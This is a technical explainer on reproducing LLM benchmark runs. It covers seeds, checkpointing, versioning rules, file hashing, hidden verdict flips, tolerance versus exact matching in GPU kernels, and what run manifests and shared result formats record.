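A rerun also restarts the random numbers. If the run in the earlier example stops after two of its three yes-or-no questions and restarts with seed 0, the third question gets the first random number, 0.84, instead of 0.42, and its answer changes from yes to no. In lm-evaluation-harness, the default seeds are 0 for Python's generator and 1234 for NumPy, PyTorch and the choice of solved examples. Running only the remaining questions with `--samples` restarts all four random sequences. Those questions may then come with different solved examples, which would change the prompts even under greedy decoding.

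Inspect can save checkpoints during long agent tasks, by default every 500,000 tokens, and continue from the latest one. Inspect's *Agent Checkpointing* explains that this restores the agent's messages, the files in selected folders and the record of time and tokens used. It doesn't restore running programs, open network connections or anything in a folder named `.cache`. If an agent had started a database server, the command would still be in its message history but the server would no longer be running, so the agent might waste time or fail. If checkpoints are on, a retry after an error also continues from the latest one, so it isn't an independent second attempt.

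Without the old records, nobody can tell which items a team retried or resumed. `eval-retry` writes a new log and leaves the old one in place. Inspect's *Eval Sets* describes a tool that runs many evaluations together and removes the logs of failed runs once a task succeeds. Gao and colleagues lost an older experiment's results file when a later, failing run saved its own file under the same name. They kept the score from the original log instead of using the new file.

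### Rerun, regrade or reuse?

When a benchmark changes, its users have to decide what to do with their old results. Terminal-Bench has built this decision into its version numbers since version 4.0.

| Part of the version number | Examples of changes | Old results |
|---|---|---|
| First, as in 3.0 to 4.0 | New tasks; corrected prompts; different data, tools or resource limits | Rerun |
| Second, as in 4.0 to 4.1 | A less strict test program; a closed loophole; an adjusted grading model | Regrade |
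| Third, as in 4.0.0 to 4.0.1 | Documentation; a more reliable reference solution; fixed versions of software that a task depends on | Reuse |

Version 4.0 changed the resource limits and removed eight tasks, so it required new runs.

A rerun can start at the earliest step that a change affects and repeat everything after it. Changing the model version, number format or batch size requires generating new answers, while correcting the rule for extracting answers requires regrading the existing ones. If only the formula for the average changes, recomputing the totals is enough.

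The rule is stricter than necessary when a new version only removes tasks, because a team with per-item records can drop those tasks and recompute its totals. In other cases the rule may be too lenient. A team that saved a Terminal-Bench agent's messages but not the files it left behind can't regrade and has to run the agent again. Reusing results after pinning a software version assumes that the earlier runs used a version that behaved the same way. A team that isn't sure can rerun a few of the affected tasks to check.

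## What does an identical summary record prove?

If two summary records are identical, the two runs had the same totals, scores and counts, but the verdicts, texts and logits behind them may still differ. Conversely, two runs with identical results often produce files that don't match, because the files also contain times, folder names and other details of each run.

### Comparing files by their hashes

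A hash function turns a file of any length into a short code. SHA-256, a common choice, gives a code of 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same bytes always give the same code, and even a small change to them gives a completely different one. For example, the hash of "hello" begins with 2cf24dba and that of "Hello" with 185f8db3. Two different files could share a hash, but with 2²⁵⁶ possible codes, an accidental match is not a practical concern.

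Comparing hashes shows only whether two files are identical, so files with different hashes may differ in one timestamp or in every result. Bronder (2026), in *Why Didn't It Check?*, tested whether two models look up a missing fact before giving a definite answer. Qwen3-32B failed to do so in 33 of 512 responses and Gemma 4 in none. The program that combines the study's result files also writes their paths into its output. Running it with relative paths instead of absolute ones therefore produces a file with the same counts but a different hash.

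File paths are one of several harmless causes. A team can remove them by putting both records into a standard form before hashing.

| Cause | Example | Standard form |
|---|---|---|
| Timestamps | 12:51:24 in one run, 09:30:02 in the other | Leave them out |
| File paths | An absolute path or a relative one | Leave them out, or start all paths at the project folder |
| Order of the entries | "correct: 140, items: 200" or "items: 200, correct: 140" | Sort the entries by name |
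| Last digits of decimals | 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, but 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.1 gives 0.6 | Store whole-number counts, or round |

Whole-number counts, such as 140 and 200 instead of 0.7, are safer, because rounding can still separate two almost equal values.

A standard form can also remove too much information. *JudgeArena* (Lushtaku, Kargi and colleagues, 2026) presents software in which one language model judges the answers of two others. Each run's manifest includes a hash of the selected question numbers that ignores their order. This is enough to confirm that two runs covered the same questions. But order can affect the batches and the random numbers, so a team investigating a changed answer also needs to know the order.

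The same question number can also refer to different questions in two runs. Batzner and colleagues reran three models on 14 benchmarks from Stanford's HELM harness and compared the results with the official ones item by item. On one benchmark, Entity-Matching, the two runs used the same recipe but had no questions in common, because the data-processing software had changed the order of the rows. A hash of the row numbers would presumably have matched, so it is safer to hash the text of the questions.

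Hashes can match because both files are empty. The SHA-256 hash of an empty file always begins with e3b0c442. Verma uses this value for the chat template in an example run record, where all the values are illustrative. In a real record, it would mean that the template was empty or that the software had failed to read it.

### Equal totals with ten flips

Suppose two runs on the same 200 items each get 140 right.

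| | Right in run 2 | Wrong in run 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Right in run 1** | 135 | 5 |
| **Wrong in run 1** | 5 | 55 |

Ten verdicts flipped, but both summary records contain 140 correct answers out of 200. In standard form, their hashes are identical.

This kind of coincidence is common. If each flip is equally likely to be a loss or a gain, ten flips have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 equally likely patterns. Of these, C(10, 5) = 252 have five losses and five gains, so the probability that the total stays the same is 252/1,024, or about 25%. The probability is 50% for two flips, 18% for 20 and still 8% for 100. An odd number of flips always changes the total.

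In principle, two runs that each get 140 of 200 answers right could differ by as many as 120 flips, if all 60 wrong answers became right and 60 of the 140 right answers became wrong. Real runs usually have far fewer flips. In Verma's caching test, Qwen3.5-9B had about 11 losses and 11 gains per 1,000 answers. A probe's accuracy can hide flips in the same way.

A team can make the summary record more informative by adding a hash of the verdicts. The team sorts the verdicts by item name, writes them as a string of 200 ones and zeros, and hashes the string. In the example, the strings differ in ten places, so the hashes differ too. Finding the ten items still requires the per-item records.

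### What each comparison can detect

| Change between two runs | Totals | Verdicts | Texts | Logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five answers become wrong and five become right | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| One answer has new wording but the same final number | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Rounding changes the logits but not the chosen tokens | No | No | No | Yes |
| A new extraction rule rejects seven answers that the old one accepted | Yes | Yes | No | No |
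| Both runs use the same wrong reference answer | No | No | No | No |

Logits are the strictest evidence about the model, but they don't show changes in scoring. Verma scored one saved set of Qwen3-8B's answers to GSM8K with three extraction rules, and the accuracy ranged from 54.6% to 90.4%. A team that wants to check a whole experiment therefore has to compare whether each answer was marked correct, as well as the model's output.

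Full logits also take up a lot of space. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens and 2 bytes per logit, 200 answers of 300 tokens each would need 18 GB. Saving only a 32-byte hash of the logits at each position takes about 2 MB. The hashes are enough to find the first position where two runs differ, but not to measure the difference. Also saving the top two logits at each position takes little extra space and shows how close the choice of token was.

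### What a match leaves open

A faulty method can reproduce perfectly. *Same Quantity, Different Answer* (Atta-Duncan, 2026) tested whether models solve a problem equally well when a number in it is written as 8,230 or as 8.23 × 10³. The prompt asked for a number and a unit on the last line. The scoring program accepted 8.23e3 but rejected 8.23 × 10³, so it marked many correct answers wrong and would do so in every rerun. Atta-Duncan found the problem by converting the rejected answers to a form the program could read and scoring them again, which removed most of the apparent weakness with scientific notation.

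A match also doesn't show that anyone repeated the experiment independently, since a cached response or a copied file matches perfectly without any new call to the model. Bronder distinguishes reproducing an analysis of stored responses from reproducing the model's behavior. Rerunning the analysis reproduced all 512 cases and 1,024 rows of scores exactly, but the behavior was much less repeatable. When Qwen answered each prompt twice with different seeds, 29 of the 31 prompts that led to an unsupported answer did so with only one seed.

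A matching hash shows that a file hasn't changed since the hash was recorded, but not how the file was produced. In a side analysis, Bronder classified six of 34 responses as predicting the result of the check the model had skipped. The output files still have their hashes, but the script and the individual classifications are lost. Bronder therefore leaves this count out of the statistical claims.

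A match also applies only to the setup and items tested. Atta-Duncan ran ten prompts twice on each of five systems, and four systems gave byte-identical answers to all ten. A system that changed its answer to 26% of prompts would still pass such a test about 5% of the time (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05), so ten prompts can rule out frequent changes but not occasional ones. The systems also processed one request at a time on one type of GPU, so the test provides no evidence about larger batches or other GPUs.

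### Exact match or tolerance?

On the fifth system, Mistral Small 4, one of the ten answers changed from 33.79 to 33.7925. Atta-Duncan's scoring compares answers as exact fractions, so at most one of the two can be correct. A rule that accepts differences of up to 0.01 would count them as the same answer.

A tolerance makes sense when correct runs can differ slightly, but a fault may cause differences of the same size. Chen (2026), in *Deterministic LLM Inference Across GPU Kernels*, measured how often this happens with two kernels that multiply matrices of 8-bit integers. Their integer sums are exact, so the order of addition makes no difference. The kernels then multiply each sum by two scale factors and round the result to bf16. Two correct kernels can do these last steps in a different order and produce results that differ by one bf16 spacing, the gap between neighboring values. Chen's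 earlier test suite therefore allowed differences of one spacing.

To see what the suite would miss, Chen added faults to a reference calculation and ran it on data from 196 layers of Qwen3-1.7B. Five types of fault affected scaling and rounding, for example by rounding an extra time or rounding toward zero instead of to the nearest value. In all 5,880 tests of these faults, the largest change in any output was either zero or exactly one spacing. The tolerance check missed all of them, and four of the five types also passed every other check. The suite was much better at detecting when the two calculations had received different inputs. Comparing the inputs directly caught every such case, and in about two-thirds of them the outputs were between 68 and 35,571 spacings apart.

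A smaller tolerance would reject correct kernels, so Chen instead removed the need for a tolerance by restricting the scale factors to powers of two. Multiplying by a power of two normally changes only the exponent of a floating-point number, so it causes no rounding and the order no longer matters. The suite can then require identical bits. With the new scale factors, the two kernels agreed at all 196 layers, up from 8, and produced identical texts for all eight test prompts at each of three model sizes, up from none. The equality check now caught rounding toward zero in all 494 tests where that rounding changed an output.

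The new scale factors changed perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, by −0.28% to +0.48%. The 0.48% increase, in the largest model, was statistically distinguishable from zero. Chen tested only one pair of kernels and one family of models, and chose the faults. But even a few realistic faults that pass show that staying within a tolerance does not make two kernels interchangeable.

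Benchmark scores have the same problem. If a team accepts a difference of one percentage point on 200 items, the comparison will miss a scoring bug that rejects two correct answers. An exact match is the better standard for steps that should be deterministic, such as building prompts, scoring saved texts and adding up verdicts, while a tolerance is more suitable for the scores of newly generated answers.

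### What belongs in a manifest

The manifest from Lushtaku and colleagues' software is a good starting point, since the software writes it automatically for every run.

| Field | Contents | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Schema version | Version of the file's layout | Reading old files correctly |
| Timestamps | Start, end and duration | Finding the matching server logs |
| Entry point | The function that started the run | Identifying the code that ran |
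| Command | The exact command line | Starting the same run again |
| Run settings | Main settings, including defaults | Noticing a default that has changed |
| Results | Wins, losses, ties, missing verdicts and win rate | Checking the published figure |
| Inputs | Number of questions and of answers from each model | Noticing an interrupted run |
| Environment | Python version and operating system | Finding compatibility problems |
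| Dependencies | Versions of the packages that the software directly requires | Installing the same packages |
| Git | Branch and commit of the code | Retrieving the same code |
| Prompt hashes | Hashes of the judge's instructions and prompt template | Noticing any change in wording |
| Question hash | Hash of the selected question numbers | Confirming that both runs used the same selection |
| Tokens and limits | Token counts, shortened texts and answers that reached a cap | Finding incomplete answers |
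| Output files | Path and size of each file | Noticing a missing file |

The counts in the results field are more useful than a score alone because they let a reader work out how the score was calculated. One sample manifest lists 30 comparisons with 3 wins, 23 losses, 2 ties, 2 missing verdicts and a win rate of 0.143. Dividing 3 by 30 gives 0.1, but the published rate is (3 + 1)/28, which counts each tie as half a win and leaves out the missing verdicts.

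Some of the fields can match even when the runs differ. The commit identifies the last committed version of the code, so it doesn't reflect uncommitted changes. An output file can also change without changing size. For example, if it stores each verdict as 0 or 1, flipping ten verdicts leaves its size the same. Storing a hash of each file, as Verma recommends, would reveal the flips.

Lushtaku and colleagues write that the manifest is enough to fully reconstruct any evaluation, but they acknowledge elsewhere in the paper that GPU calculations and hosted models can still prevent an exact repeat. The manifest also has no separate fields for several things that can change a result.

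| Field to add | What to record | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Batch size | The number of inputs in each forward pass, not only the maximum or "auto" | It can change the order of addition and therefore the tokens |
| GPU | Model, number of GPUs and how they share the layers | Different models of GPU can give different logits for the same input |
| Number format | Separate formats for weights, calculations and the KV cache, plus any quantization | It determines how large the rounding errors are |
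| Memory limits | GPU memory available to the server; guaranteed memory and kill threshold for each container | GPU memory can determine the batch size, and a container limit can stop a program |
| Kill rule | What ends an attempt, whether the harness retries it and how it counts in the score | The same crashes can give different scores |

Actual batch sizes are harder to obtain than the other values. Verma points out that a scheduler label such as "continuous" is not enough to reconstruct the batches that occurred. An exact replay may need a log of when requests arrived and which ones the server processed together. For an ordinary benchmark run, a list of batch sizes is a reasonable compromise.

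Verma also suggests that an automatic check should reject a run if required fields or the scorer version are missing, or if the model version is a name such as "main". The model behind such a name can change, so two manifests could match even though the runs used different models.

### Shared formats for results

Harnesses store results in different formats, so Batzner and colleagues provide programs that convert the output of Inspect, HELM and lm-evaluation-harness into their shared format, Every Eval Ever. By May 2026, their public collection covered 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks, with results from papers and leaderboards as well as harnesses.

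The format gives each run a random identifier instead of deriving one from its settings, so repeated and conflicting runs stay separate. For example, published scores for LLaMA 65B on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, include both 63.7 and 48.8 because the evaluators used different harnesses. The collection can keep both results, along with information about where they came from.

A shared format also helps when two tools use one name for different measures. Perplexity is

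exp(L / N),

where L is the total prediction error over a text, as a sum of negative log-probabilities, and N is the length of the text. Some scripts count the length in tokens and others in words. For Llama-2-7B, the same L gives 5.47 per token and 8.79 per word. The format has fields for stating which version a score uses.

Much of the information is still missing, however. The serving platform is unknown or absent for 98% of the results in the collection. Averaged over the 31 source formats, only 23% of results include the temperature, and only 23% include the limit on output tokens. An automatic check confirms that a submitted file has the required fields, but most of the settings needed for a rerun are optional.

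In the shared format, a summary can include the row count of its per-item file and a checksum, which is a hash that reveals whether the file has been damaged or altered. The checksum will rarely match between two runs, because the per-item records can include details such as how long each answer took. A separate hash of only the verdicts is therefore still useful for comparing runs.

Conversion can also introduce differences. If an Inspect log has no score for an item, the converter generates a verdict by comparing the answer with the reference text. Anyone comparing converted files should use the same version of the converter for both runs and check the totals against the original logs.

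### A short example record

The following record could describe one of the two runs with 140 correct answers, if the model had to write a short program for each item. All values are invented, and the hashes are shortened.

```
results
  items: 200    correct: 140    wrong: 57
  reached token cap: 2    killed: 1    missing: 0
  hash of item texts:     51c0...
  hash of prompt tokens:  a7e4...
  hash of output texts:   0d93...
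  hash of verdicts:       c82f...
```

setup
  model: example-8b, revision 4f1d...
  harness: version 2.3.1, commit 88ab...
  scorer: run_tests, version 4
  decoding: greedy, at most 1,024 new tokens
  GPU: one H100 with 80 GB
  number format: bf16 for weights, calculations and KV cache
  batch sizes: 32 (six times), 8 (once)
  server memory: 72 GB for weights and cache
  container memory: 2 GB guaranteed, killed above 6 GB
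  kill rule: stop after 300 seconds or above 6 GB;
             count as wrong; no retry

run details (leave out when comparing)
  started: 2026-12-01 09:30:02
  folder: /data/runs/17
```

To compare two such records, a team would hash the results and setup sections separately. If the setups match but the results don't, the hashes inside the results section help locate the first difference. In the example with ten flips, the item and prompt hashes would match, but the verdict hashes would not.

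### What to check when two runs disagree

Verma lists the records to compare for several common symptoms, and warns that a difference between them is where an investigation starts, not its conclusion. It is sensible to begin with checks that need no GPU:

1. **Recompute both totals from the saved verdicts.** Make sure that both runs count ties, missing items and killed attempts in the same way.
2. **Compare the text of the items.** If the runs used different questions, as in the Entity-Matching case, their verdicts can't be paired.
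3. **Compare the prompt tokens.** This reveals changes in templates, solved examples and inserted dates.
4. **Compare how the answers ended.** Look for token caps, timeouts, kills and empty texts. In another of Batzner and colleagues' comparisons, the official answers of the Pythia model were empty and scored zero, while the new run produced text and got a low score.
5. **Compare the output texts.** If a text is the same but its verdict changed, the cause is in the scoring. Score both sets of saved answers with the same version of the scorer.
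6. **Find the first token that differs.** A near tie between the top two logits suggests rounding, while a large gap suggests a fault or a different input.
7. **Compare the setups and test the differences one at a time.** Run the affected items again with the original batch size, then the original attention kernel, and so on. If the items depend on the composition of the batch, run the whole batch.
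8. **Repeat the original setup without changes.** If its results vary as much as the two runs did, the disagreement may be ordinary variation.

These checks don't always find the cause. In Batzner and colleagues' comparison, about 92% of the scores agreed on WikiFact, a benchmark of factual questions, a rate consistent with random sampling. Some smaller disagreements on other benchmarks remained unexplained. Without details of the serving software, the saved records may show which items changed but not why.
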